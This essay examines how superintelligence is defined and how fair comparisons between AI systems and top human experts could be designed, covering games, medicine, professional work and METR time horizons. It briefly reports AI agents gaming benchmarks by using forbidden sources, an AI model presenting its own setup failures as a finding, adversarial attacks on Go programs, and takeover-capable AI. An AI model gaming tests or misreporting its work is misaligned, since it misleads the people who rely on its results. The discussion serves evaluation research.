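The threshold depends heavily on the population. If the best human is only one in a thousand, the AI needs 9.3 standard deviations instead of 14.3, so it could qualify more easily in a small profession. For ASI, the AI Futures Project therefore imagines a profession in which everyone who took the SAT, the American college entrance test, has trained for the job.

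This unit measures how rare a performance would be among people, not how good it is. If human ability has a hard limit, an AI just above that limit outperforms every possible person, and the formula gives it an infinite lead. By this measure, a moped slightly faster than any human could ever run would be infinitely far ahead of the best sprinter.

### Does intelligence have a unit?

The newsletter Notes from the Circus objects more generally that nobody has shown that intelligence comes in amounts. It relies on the psychologist Joel Michell, who argued in 1997 that an attribute is a quantity only if its instances can be added as well as ranked. Length meets this condition because two one-meter sticks laid end to end make two meters. Michell complained that psychologists built tests that assign numbers to people without first establishing that what they were measuring was a quantity.

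An IQ score shows how far someone is from the average of a reference group. The scale has no true zero, so a person who scores 140 isn't twice as intelligent as one who scores 70. Yet people often talk about AI as if intelligence could be measured in amounts. Altman, for example, has written about the value of "linearly increasing intelligence", which makes sense only if equal steps on some scale are equal amounts of intelligence.

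A scale without a true zero can still show that one gap is twice another, as long as its steps are equal. On the Celsius scale, which has an arbitrary zero, a rise from 10 to 30 degrees is twice as large as a rise from 10 to 20, even though 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10.

Some scales don't have equal steps. The Mohs scale ranks minerals by which ones can scratch which. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard. If intelligence can only be ranked this way, saying that one gap in intelligence is twice another has no definite meaning.

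In 1904, Charles Spearman found that children who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Defenders of a single scale can cite this as evidence that people have different amounts of one general ability. But Notes from the Circus cites a 2006 model by Han van der Maas and colleagues that produces the same pattern without any general ability, because separate abilities help one another develop. Even if people do have a general ability, the same scale might not fit machines with very different strengths and weaknesses.

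Another reply is to measure what a system achieves instead of its intelligence. Hours, errors and games won all have units. If an AI does in one hour what takes the best expert 100 hours, it is 100 times faster at that task, however intelligence is defined.

In chess, this reply works even for multiples of a gap, because a given difference in Elo points always means the same expected score. Suppose the ordinary professional has a rating of 2500. Carlsen's peak is 382 points higher, so an engine needs 2882 + 764 = 3646 to be twice as far above him as he is above the professional. If the ordinary professional has a rating of 2550 instead, the engine needs only 3546. Whether an engine rated 3600 qualifies therefore depends on the choice of professional, but the question has a clear answer once somebody chooses one.

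Elsewhere the same outcomes can give very different gaps. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead estimate that top AI researchers have about four times as much "research taste" as the median researcher, measured by the value they get from each experiment they choose. If the median researcher scores 1, the top researcher scores 4. Suppose an AI is ahead of the top researcher by twice the gap between the top and median researchers. If the gap is a difference, it is 3 points, so the AI scores 4 + 6 = 10. If the gap is a ratio, doubling it means multiplying by four twice, so the AI scores 4 × 16 = 64. The AI is either 2.5 or 16 times as good as the top researcher, and the data on experiments can't show which reading is right.

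The standard deviations in the definition of ASI avoid this choice, because they depend only on how people rank. But there are no ranks above the top of the human range, where a definition of superintelligence most needs them, so any number of standard deviations beyond that point comes from the assumed normal curve.

The objection therefore succeeds against claims that an AI is twice as intelligent as a person overall, but not against claims about how much faster or more accurate it is at particular tasks. A definition could require, for instance, that a system make no more than a tenth of the best experts' errors on nearly every task in a published list. That threshold would be arbitrary, but people could check whether a system met it.

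### "Overwhelming superintelligence"

Some people have begun to use "superintelligence" without requiring a large margin over humans. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz saw a substantial chance of superintelligence in 2027. He included systems that can fully automate AI research or do all digital tasks, and used "full superintelligence" or "a traditional ASI" for something more powerful.

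The same month, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. A reader who takes this as a forecast of "superintelligence" and knows the AI Futures Project's own definition of ASI will expect a much more capable system than the forecast describes.

Some writers on AI risk have proposed the term "overwhelming superintelligence" for AI so much smarter than humanity as a whole that people could keep up only by changing just as drastically, probably by augmenting their own intelligence. They distinguish it from more moderate superintelligences that people might manage to control. They chose a clumsy phrase instead of defending the plain word "superintelligence" because they think few people will want to use the phrase casually, so it will keep its meaning.

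Critics reply that "superintelligence" already has the right meaning. Bostrom's definition never covered chess programs, and the critics see no reason to abandon it because of marketing or arguments on social media. Supporters answer that most researchers may end up studying the weaker systems, and that insisting on the old meaning would then cause constant misunderstandings.

A different criticism is that "overwhelming" doesn't describe a level of intelligence. Whether an AI can overwhelm humanity also depends on its resources and on how well people have prepared, so a system that could overwhelm a careless world might fail against a well-defended one. The AI also might not need to be much smarter than people, since human conquerors have taken over large parts of the world with only limited advantages in intelligence over those around them. Supporters consider this breadth useful because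 they want to avoid being overwhelmed, and better defenses are one way to do that.

The term may also blur the difference between an AI that people can't control and one that could build such an AI if it had enough computing power. People might manage the second kind by limiting its resources, but it would be too late to do that with the first.

These criticisms matter because readers can mistake the phrase for a measurement of how far ahead an AI is. One critic suggested "takeover-capable AI" instead, which describes the danger directly without specifying how much smarter than people the system has to be.

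## What a fair comparison with top humans would require

In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares define smarter-than-human AI by how it would do in "a fair comparison" with the most competent people, but don't explain what would make the comparison fair. People have argued for decades about whether machines beat them fairly at games, so games are a good place to look for an answer. In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019) observe that people usually call a contest unfair when something that shouldn't affect the result strongly favors one side. For example, a chess tournament would be unfair if physically strong people started with extra pieces, but weightlifting isn't considered unfair to weak people because it is meant to test strength.

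Whether a comparison is fair depends on what it is meant to measure. For smarter-than-human AI, that is the ability to solve problems and find out what is true. A good protocol keeps selectively chosen tasks, weak human opponents or extra attempts for one side from deciding the result.

### Performance and competence

A test measures what somebody does, which may be less than they are able to do. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, the psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) calls what they do "performance" and what they are able to do "competence", a distinction that comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky. He gives the example of babies, who drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. But babies stare longer at an object that seems to float in the air than at one resting on a surface. They do expect things to fall, and may drop toys only because they can't control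 their hands well.

Firestone found three ways to separate performance from competence in research on image recognition. One is to give the machine human limitations. Human eyes blur fine detail before the brain can use it. Changes to a photograph that are too small for people to see can make a program label it as something completely different, and some researchers took this as proof that programs and people process images very differently. But when researchers designed changes to fool programs that viewed pictures through a model of the retina, the changes became visible, and people who saw the pictures briefly made the same mistakes.

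Another way to make the comparison fair is to give people the same limitations as the machine. One program, which had to choose from a fixed list of labels, labeled a pattern of bars and swirls "crossword puzzle". No person would call it that in their own words, but people given the same list agreed with the program more often than chance would predict.

A fair comparison sometimes requires giving people and programs different versions of a task. People can recognize an object from a small patch of a photograph until the patch shrinks below a critical size, when their accuracy collapses. Programs' accuracy also collapses when the patches are chosen to suit programs. It had seemed to decline gradually because researchers had tested the programs on patches that suited people.

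Some differences between humans and machines remain even when the comparison is fair. Researchers trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two shapes were the same, which is trivial for people, and all nine did little better than guessing. The test conditions didn't seem to explain the failure, so Firestone concludes that those networks lacked the ability.

The way language models are tested can also lower their scores. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. With a basic setup, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21.0% and OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%. Many agents stopped early, so a second setup prevented this and instructed them to work in small steps. The score for o1 rose to 24.4% and Claude's fell to 16.1%, reversing their ranking. A protocol should therefore let the AI's developers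 choose the setup, using practice tasks.

Critics can also be unfair to machines by judging them against an inflated idea of what humans can do. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls this "anthropofabulation". Having real people take the same test would correct it.

Firestone's methods test whether machines and people think alike, not which of them is better. A crane lifts more than a person even though it lifts differently. His distinction is most useful for interpreting defeats, because the test's setup may have caused the loss.

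### Choose the tasks before seeing the results

If an AI beats the best experts on ten of 20 tasks, a company can report only those ten and truthfully announce ten wins out of ten, while a critic can report only the other ten. To prevent this, the testers should publish a list of task types and a method for drawing tasks from it before anyone runs the AI. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a set of standards for reporting AI tests, similarly calls for a plan in advance and for checks on whether a system could game the test. The plan should also specify how results will be combined, since that choice can change the verdict.

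The AI must not have seen the tasks during training. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from WebQuestions, a test of factual knowledge. The language model BART got 76% right on questions it had seen in training, but less than 2% on those for which it had seen neither the question nor the answer. A score on the whole test therefore depends heavily on how many of its questions were in the training data.

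Writing new questions is safer than trying to remove old ones from the training data, because copies and discussions of old questions spread across the internet. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses eight new tasks to test how well AI systems and human experts design experiments in AI research. Jaffe and Sherburn spent about 30 hours on each task, checked that nobody could score well by copying a solution to a similar problem, and kept the tasks secret. Because of this secrecy, outsiders can't check whether the tasks are sensible. Jaffe and Sherburn published one task they had decided not to use, which gives readers some idea of the rest. An independent body could check more thoroughly by inspecting all the tasks in confidence.

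The answer key for a new task can still contain errors. In SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tests on which AI systems outscored people in six, Declerck and colleagues found a question about what affects the motion of an object. The key marked "mass of the object" as true and "the object's mass" as false. A careful expert would lose a point for a correct answer, while a program trained on similar questions may have learned the habits of the people who wrote the key. Experts who aren't taking part in the comparison should check the key beforehand.

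### Recruit the best people

An AI can look superhuman because the humans it is compared with are mediocre. Collins (2024), in *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, gives the example of a 2023 study that compared ChatGPT with doctors who had answered medical questions on Reddit. Raters judged 78% of ChatGPT's answers good or very good, but only 22% of the doctors'. The doctors probably weren't doing their best work on a forum, so the study doesn't show how ChatGPT would compare with the same doctors in their clinics, let alone with the best doctors.

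Recruiting more people helps less than one might expect. Suppose that people's scores on a test follow a normal curve, and that *n* people are chosen at random. The expected best score, in standard deviations above the average, is

E(n) = ∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(n−1) dx

where φ is the height of the normal curve at *x*, and Φ is the share of people who score below *x*. The term Φ(x)^(n−1) is the chance that all the other recruits score lower. The last column of the table gives the number of people in a profession of 200,000 who would score above that level.

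| Number of recruits | Expected best score, in standard deviations above the average | People in the profession who are better |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | About 40,000 |
| 10 | 1.54 | About 12,000 |
| 100 | 2.51 | About 1,200 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | About 120 |

If the average score is 500 and the standard deviation is 100, the best of ten recruits can be expected to score about 654. An AI that scores 750 would easily beat that person but lose to about 1,240 people in the profession. Even the best of 1,000 recruits, with an expected score of about 824, would be well below the best person in the profession, at about 950. Real scores may not follow a normal curve so far from the average, so the last figure is especially uncertain.

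The calculation assumes random recruitment, but a tester who wants top performers should seek out specific people. Chess has a rating list for this, while in other fields the tester has to rely on prizes, past work and the opinions of other experts, all of which are imperfect. For *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 people with research experience directly related to their tasks, many from leading AI companies and universities. At least two people attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for comparison. These experts were far above the average programmer, but there were only about three per task, so better people probably existed elsewhere.

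The best score in a group is also partly luck. If half of the variation in scores comes from luck, the person who scored 654 is expected to have a true level of only about 577, because

expected true level = average + (share of variation due to ability) × (score − average)

and 500 + 0.5 × 154 = 577. Giving the winner a second set of tasks solves this problem, because a lucky score is unlikely to repeat itself. The same applies to an AI that developers chose because it got the best score among many versions.

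Top performers also need a reason to try. Workers on one SuperGLUE test earned an average of $3.60 an hour, and those on several others earned $23.75. Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay explains part of the machines' large lead on the first test, though nobody has tested this by paying people more. Jaffe and Sherburn valued their experts' time at $119 an hour. Testers could also pay a bonus for good results, since an hourly wage pays people the same whether or not they concentrate.

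Practice matters because an expert may not know the format of the test. Jaffe and Sherburn paid each expert to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field before starting, but the experts still had trouble with the interface. They had to describe each experiment to an AI program that carried it out, and a monitor rejected an average of 5.6 descriptions per attempt, mostly for leaving out necessary details. The best model averaged 0.5 rejections. The experts' rejection rate was 69% lower near the end of their attempts than near the beginning, which suggests that they were still learning to use the system. A few practice tasks would have let them learn it before the test began. The rejections may have had little effect on their scores, because rejected experiments didn't use up their computing time.

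### Match the conditions or report the differences

Canaan and colleagues list seven ways a game between a person and a machine can be unfair. The list is also useful for other kinds of work.

| Type of fairness | What should be equal | Example of a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The information each side receives | An early version of AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, could see the whole visible map at once, while people had to move a camera |
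| Output | The actions each side can take, and how fast | OpenAI's program for the game Dota 2 could choose a target directly, while people had to move a mouse |
| Experience | Time spent on the task or similar ones | A program can play far more games than a person has time for |
| Knowledge | Access to facts that others have compiled | Deep Blue had a database of chess openings |
| Computing power | The amount of calculation | A chess program can try out millions of positions, but a player may not use a second board |
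| Psychology | Exposure to fear, tiredness and pressure | Only the human gets nervous |
| Common sense | General knowledge of the world | People can guess that coins are worth collecting and fire is dangerous |

Testers can remove some of these differences. AlphaStar beat two professional players in private matches. Its developers then made it move a camera as people do, and it lost a live match to one of the same players. One match can't show that the camera caused the loss, but the change removed a difference that had made the earlier wins hard to interpret.

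In *TasteVal*, the AI and the experts both directed the same programming assistant, so fast typing and good coding gave neither side an advantage. Each side had 120 hours to finish and could use one graphics processor for 40 hours. An expert's attempt cost $9,123 on average, including wages, while an attempt by Claude Opus 5.5 cost $282. The cost of one expert attempt would have paid for about 32 by the AI, so giving both sides the same budget would be a very different comparison from giving them the same hours.

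The tools people are allowed to use also affect what a result means. Starace and colleagues let participants use AI assistants such as ChatGPT, while Jaffe and Sherburn didn't let their experts use AI to design experiments or interpret results. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI can build other AI agents, gave people an assistant powered by Claude Opus 4.8, the same model they were competing against. This comparison shows whether a person adds anything to the AI, much like the "human obsolescence" test that Genewein and colleagues considered. Testing whether AI is smarter than unaided people requires having the people work without AI.

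Both sides also have to follow the rules. Without checks, an AI can get a high score by copying or cheating. Starace and colleagues forbade agents to look at the original authors' code, and disqualified ten of 646 runs for using forbidden sources. Jaffe and Sherburn checked every run for scores the AI had obtained by breaking the rules. The most common violation was training on data meant only for checking progress.

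When conditions can't be the same, the tester should list the differences so readers can judge how much they matter. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) compares an AI with contestants at the International Olympiad in Informatics and shows their conditions side by side. The contestants had five hours a day for three problems, while the AI gave one response per run.

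*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, asks developers who compare an AI with humans to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. It also asks them to explain any differences between the AI's test and the human one. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three leading developers' reports from spring 2025 against the standard and found that they included many of the recommended details inconsistently and omitted a few.

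### Test at several time limits

Whether an AI or a person scores higher can depend on the time limit. For *PaperBench*, Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning. Three people tried to replicate each of four papers, and after a week only the best of the three continued. At first o1 was ahead, because it could write a lot of code while people were still reading the paper. But its score hardly improved after the first hour, and the people overtook it after about 24 hours of work. On three of the papers, the best human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for o1.

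A tester who stopped after a few hours would have concluded that the AI was better. Starace and colleagues said this pattern was consistent with RE-Bench (2024), an earlier test with seven research-engineering tasks. Newer models make better use of long periods. In *TasteVal*, for example, 43% of runs by Claude Fable 5.1 still improved after 30 hours of computing time, compared with 21% for GPT-5. A fair test should still record both sides' scores at several points, so that readers can see whether the lead changes.

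In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo defines a t-AGI as an AI that does better than most experts at most cognitive tasks when each expert has time *t* for the task.

| Time for the human expert | Examples of tasks |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Recognizing an object, judging whether a sentence is grammatical |
| 1 minute | Answering questions about a short text, looking up a fact |
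| 1 hour | Sitting an exam, diagnosing a patient |
| 1 day | Reviewing a scientific paper, negotiating a business deal |
| 1 month | Writing an operating system, making a scientific discovery |
| 1 year | Almost everything |

Ngo thinks a year is enough because people can nearly always divide longer projects into smaller parts. He compares AI with experts instead of ordinary people because most people have little experience of most tasks, so a comparison with them at programming or chess means little.

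A 1-year AGI beats most experts but might still be worse than the best ones. Ngo therefore also defines a (t,n)-AGI, which beats any group of *n* people working together on a task for time *t*. A (1 year, 1)-AGI would beat any individual, including the best, so it is close to Yudkowsky and Soares's smarter-than-human AI. Ngo usually thinks of superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which could beat all of humanity working together for a year.

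These definitions limit the humans' time but not the AI's. Ngo leaves open how many copies of the AI run and for how long, because he expects that an AI that can do a task at all will nearly always need only a tiny share of the world's computing power. That may be true, but under his definition an AI that needs ten years to beat an expert's one-hour answer would still count as a 1-hour AGI. A tester would have to set a limit for the AI as well.

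### Count every attempt

If an AI has a probability *p* of solving a problem in one attempt, and its attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

An AI with a 20% chance of success on each attempt is likely to fail if it tries once, but has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

| Attempts | AI with a 20% chance per attempt | Expert with a 60% chance per attempt |
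|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 60% |
| 3 | 49% | 94% |
| 5 | 67% | 99% |
| 10 | 89% | More than 99.9% |

The expert is better in every row. But if a report gives the AI ten attempts and the expert one, the AI will come out ahead, 89% to 60%. Even five attempts would be enough. In *TasteVal*, equal spending would have bought the AI 32 attempts, and an AI with a 20% chance per attempt would almost certainly succeed at least once in that many.

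Extra attempts help only if someone or something can recognize a correct answer. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof, so nine failed proofs do no harm if the tenth is correct, but nobody can check ten business plans this way. If an AI has an 89% chance of producing at least one correct answer in ten attempts, but has to choose one answer and picks a correct one only half the time when there is one, its chance of success falls to about 45%.

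The formula also assumes that failures are independent. An AI might score 20% because it always solves the same fifth of the problems and never solves the rest. Ten attempts would then leave its score at 20%. The tester can check for this by running the AI several times on each problem.

The simplest fair rule is to let both sides try as many ideas as they like within their budgets but submit only one final answer. Jaffe and Sherburn did this. The AI and the experts could see how well each solution did on one set of data, and then chose a solution to be scored on a second, hidden set. The hidden set matters because when people choose the best of many solutions by its score on one set of data, part of that score is luck.

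Testers should count failures by both the humans and the AI. *AppSci-Bench* compares each human attempt with the average of three successful builds by the AI. If other builds failed, leaving them out makes the AI look more reliable than it is. *Think Fast* (2026), which measures how long tasks take people, uses times only from the 495 of 733 attempts that were correct. Its estimates therefore leave out the time spent by people who couldn't solve a problem.

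The best human attempt isn't equivalent to the average AI attempt either. *TasteVal* used the best of about three attempts as the experts' standard, but averaged each model's score over six runs per task. This favored the humans, which is reasonable in a comparison with top people. But if a report compares the best of three people with the best of 100 AI runs, the AI's extra runs give it an advantage unrelated to its usual performance.

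### Grade blind

Graders who know that a machine wrote an essay may mark it down for that reason, or be impressed that a machine could write it at all. They should see the work without names and in random order, as graders did in *Deep Research for Recommender Systems* (2026), which compared reports by different AI systems. That study also gave graders a specific description of each score, so that they didn't rely only on general impressions.

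Removing names may not be enough to make the grading blind, since AI writing often has a recognizable style. The tester can check by asking graders to guess who wrote each piece and seeing whether they are usually right.

Other participants may also need to be unaware of whether they are dealing with a person or an AI. *People escalate against a competitor labelled human and hold back* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,395 participants competed more aggressively against an opponent labeled human than against one labeled an optimizing machine. An AI negotiator might therefore get better or worse terms than a human one because the other side knows what it is. In *TasteVal*, the programming assistant that carried out the experiments wasn't told whether its instructions came from a person or a model.

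Before grading starts, the tester has to decide how to combine several people's answers. On most SuperGLUE tests, the human score was based on the majority answer of several people, but on one it was the average of individual scores. The two methods can give very different results. If five people each have an 80% chance of being right and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 94% of the time. An AI that scores 90% would then be above the individual average but below the majority score.

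### Report the uncertainty

A small lead may depend on which tasks the test happened to include. Suppose the AI's average lead varies from task to task with a standard deviation of *a*, and from run to run on the same task with a standard deviation of *b*. With *T* tasks and *n* runs on each, the standard error of the AI's overall lead is

√(a²/T + b²/(T × n))

If *a* is 20 points and *b* is 10, a test with eight tasks and six runs per task has a standard error of about 7.2 points, so a lead of less than about 14 points could easily be due to chance. Doubling the number of runs per task only reduces the standard error to about 7.1, while doubling the number of tasks reduces it to about 5.1.

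Jaffe and Sherburn had the same problem, because the results for their eight tasks often differed by factors of ten or more. They measured how much less computing time a model needed than the experts to reach the same score. The estimate for Claude Fable 5.1 was a factor of 1.72, with a 95% interval from 0.75 to 3.70, so the model may have been anywhere from somewhat less efficient than the best experts to nearly four times as efficient.

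Even that interval is probably too narrow. Jaffe and Sherburn calculated it by repeatedly resampling the tasks and the AI's runs but kept the human attempts fixed. With only about three experts per task, a different group could have set a noticeably higher or lower standard. A claim about top humans needs an interval that includes this uncertainty, and only testing more top humans would reduce that uncertainty much.

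Declerck and colleagues recommend publishing each person's answers so that others can recalculate the human score under a different rule. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* would similarly require testers to keep records of each AI run and disclose the random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in a test, so that others can repeat the test.

### Speed, copying and a lifetime of learning

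A tester can follow all these steps and still not make the two sides equal, because "equal time" could mean the same time on the clock or the same amount of thinking. If an AI thinks 50 times as fast as a person and both get a week, the AI does nearly a year's worth of human thinking. If both are limited to the amount of thinking a person does in a week, the AI gets less than three and a half hours.

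An AI's owner can run 1,000 copies of it, but nobody can copy a human expert. Limiting the AI to one copy makes the contest look more even, but a copy isn't a natural unit, because the same computers could run one large system or many small ones. Canaan and colleagues consider measuring computing power by electricity, number of neurons or number of positions a player examines, and find problems with each. For example, it is hard to separate the energy a chess player uses to play from the energy they use to stay alive.

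Learning before the test is even harder to equalize. A language model trains on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, but it hasn't spent ten years in a laboratory. A commenter on Ngo's essay pointed out that decades of thought let the physicist Edward Witten instantly answer string theory questions that were far beyond the AI of the time. A comparison that counts only the time he takes to answer leaves out most of the work behind the answer.

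Ngo replied that it would be unfair to choose questions from exactly the area an expert has studied, since an AI could equally well ask questions that no person could answer in a second. Another commenter objected that some things, such as surgery or higher mathematics, take people much longer than a year to learn, so an AI could be a 1-year AGI and still be unable to learn a new profession.

One way to reduce the problem is to test both sides on something new and count the time they spend learning it. The first commenter imagined giving a skilled tinkerer a strange machine, unlike anything described on the internet, and letting them take it apart for weeks. Memorized answers would be of little use because neither an AI nor a person would start with specific knowledge of the machine, though they would still differ in their general knowledge of machines.

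### Are these unfair advantages?

Some people think speed, perfect memory and direct access to data should not count in a comparison with humans. An article on the website Motherboard called the advantages of OpenAI's Dota 2 program "basically cheating", because tournaments have disqualified people for using a mouse that can carry out programmed sequences of actions. On this view, a contest should measure how well each side makes decisions, and winning by clicking faster doesn't show that a machine understands the game better.

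Others consider these advantages part of the ability being measured. Canaan and colleagues point out that people praise a chess player who knows more openings, calculates further ahead or stays calmer under pressure, but may call the same strengths unfair in a machine. They add that abilities that seem unfair in a game, such as acting very quickly or using huge amounts of information, may be what people want from AI in the real world.

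Both views become absurd at the extreme. If people may use every tool the machine has, they can use a copy of the machine itself, and one program ends up playing another. A machine that must give up everything that looks like mere calculation can't play at all, because everything a computer does is calculation. Canaan and colleagues conclude that a contest can be completely fair only if the machine is essentially equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human.

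No test can remove every difference between people and AI, but the results can still be meaningful if the test removes the differences that are irrelevant to the claim. Speed and the ability to be copied should count when the claim is about jobs, scientific discoveries or the danger from hostile AI, because anyone who uses the AI will take advantage of them. They should count for much less when the claim is that a machine reasons better than people, since they can make up for poor reasoning.

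Yudkowsky and Soares's definition is closer to the first kind of claim, because it concerns what an AI can achieve, however it does so. But the definition compares the AI with individual people, so it is unclear whether the AI may use thousands of copies of itself. A tester could run the comparison twice, once with a single copy under the same time limit as the experts and once with all the speed and copies that the experts' budget would buy. An AI that wins both times is better than the experts in both senses. If it wins only the second time, its owner can get better answers from it than from the experts, but the result doesn't show that it reasons better than they do.

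## What comparisons with humans have found

Nobody has published a comparison between one AI and the best people across a wide range of tasks. Researchers have instead compared many systems with many groups of people, usually in one field at a time. These groups have included world champions, general practitioners and freelance programmers.

### Go

In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players of his generation, by four games to one. The next year it won all three of its games against Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player.

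In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) looked for weaknesses that champions had missed. They trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest publicly available Go programs. The new program learned to beat KataGo in almost every game, although amateurs could beat the new program. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, then learned its strategy and beat KataGo without a computer's help during the games.

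These results form a circle. KataGo beats champions, champions beat amateurs, amateurs beat the attacking program, and the attacking program beats KataGo. On average, KataGo is far ahead of people who play normally, but it isn't ahead in its worst case.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses for Go programs, including extra training against the known attack and a different type of neural network. Some defenses stopped that attack, but newly trained attackers beat every defended program most of the time.

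The weakness doesn't show that people are better at Go. They found it only after a computer had played an enormous number of games against a copy of KataGo that couldn't learn from its defeats. No challenger gets to practice like that against a human champion, who might have similar weaknesses. But an AI can be superhuman at Go and still lose to people, which matters for any AI that has to withstand people trying to make it fail.

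### Medical diagnosis

Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator diagnoses simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. In *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, King and Nori (2025) reported that it correctly diagnosed up to 85% of a set of cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, more than four times the rate of experienced physicians. The test used 304 cases and 21 American and British doctors, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*. The doctors had to work without colleagues, textbooks or AI, so they had less help than usual.

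A later study, which Microsoft published in the journal *Science* in October 2026, gave physicians reference materials. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports these results:

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Generalist physicians with reference materials |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

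On the very hard cases, the physicians' error rate was nearly four times the AI's (64% against 17%). The AI's lead was smaller but still large (53% against 20%) on the more typical cases, which look more like a doctor's ordinary work.

The physicians' 36% is well above the roughly one in five that the 2025 result implies. The two studies used different cases and doctors, so the difference doesn't prove that the reference materials helped.

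The comparison is with generalists. The journal's cases are hard even for specialists, and a general practitioner would normally refer such a patient to someone else. A comparison with top humans would need a panel of specialists, because nobody knows at the start which disease the patient has. Reference materials are a poor substitute for a colleague who has seen the disease before.

The cases were also simulations, so nobody had to examine a patient, calm a frightened one or notice that someone's story was inconsistent. The study is strong evidence that MAI-DxO is better than generalists at one part of medicine, reasoning from the facts of a case to a diagnosis.

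### Professional work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) compares AI with experienced professionals in 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and engineers. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work and supplied a finished product for each. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared the AI's product with the human one without knowing which was which.

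In the first results, graders judged the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. These figures count ties in the AI's favor, which makes a difference near 50%. If two sides are equally good and a share *t* of comparisons are ties, each side's share of wins and ties is

50% + t ÷ 2

GPT-5.4 won or tied 83% of the comparisons and lost 17%. Ties count in full for both sides, so two equal sides would each score 60% if 20% of comparisons were ties. Ties can't explain a score as high as 83%, because GPT-5.4 must have won more often than it lost unless more than about two thirds of the comparisons were ties.

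Each comparison is with one experienced professional, not the best in the field. The tasks come with the information needed to do them, so nobody has to find out what a client really wants. When results are scored by counting wins, a disastrous mistake counts the same as any other loss.

OpenAI has since built a harder internal version, GDPval v2, with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than its predecessor, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). This figure compares two models, so it doesn't measure either against professionals.

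The research group Epoch AI instead judged whether it would accept the AI's work from an employee. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave six models tasks that the staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for revision. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

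*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six newer models in November, including the two in its title, and none met the standard for employees either.

The results of GDPval and Epoch's test are compatible, because an AI's product can be better than a professional's and still need corrections, as the professional's might too. Epoch's 65% would be easier to interpret if we also had a score for an employee's first draft. Hong and colleagues also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. Removing it makes sense for tracking the work AI hasn't mastered, but if testers drop every task that AI masters, AI will always seem to fail.

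### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the "50% time horizon", the length of task that an AI is predicted to complete half the time. The length refers to the human's working time, not the AI's. METR fits a curve of this form to each AI's results:

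P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the AI's horizon, and *b* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 40 hours and *b* is 1, the AI has an 83% chance of completing an eight-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a 160-hour task.

The human times come mostly from contractors. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes these contractors as professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity with about five years of experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so two and eight hours give four hours. The contractors are skilled but not top performers, and they start each task with about as much context as a new employee, so someone who already knew the project could be much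 faster.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the sample of people is very small and biased, and that the tasks are unrealistic. A computer scores them, few penalize mistakes, and none involve working with anyone else. METR itself warns against taking a long horizon to mean that a model can do a job. These objections are strong reasons not to use the horizon to predict when AI will replace workers, but weaker reasons not to use it to compare models, since all the models face the same tasks.

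The human data are weakest for the longest tasks. In the version of the test that METR (2026) released in January, only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours had measured human times, and the rest had estimates.

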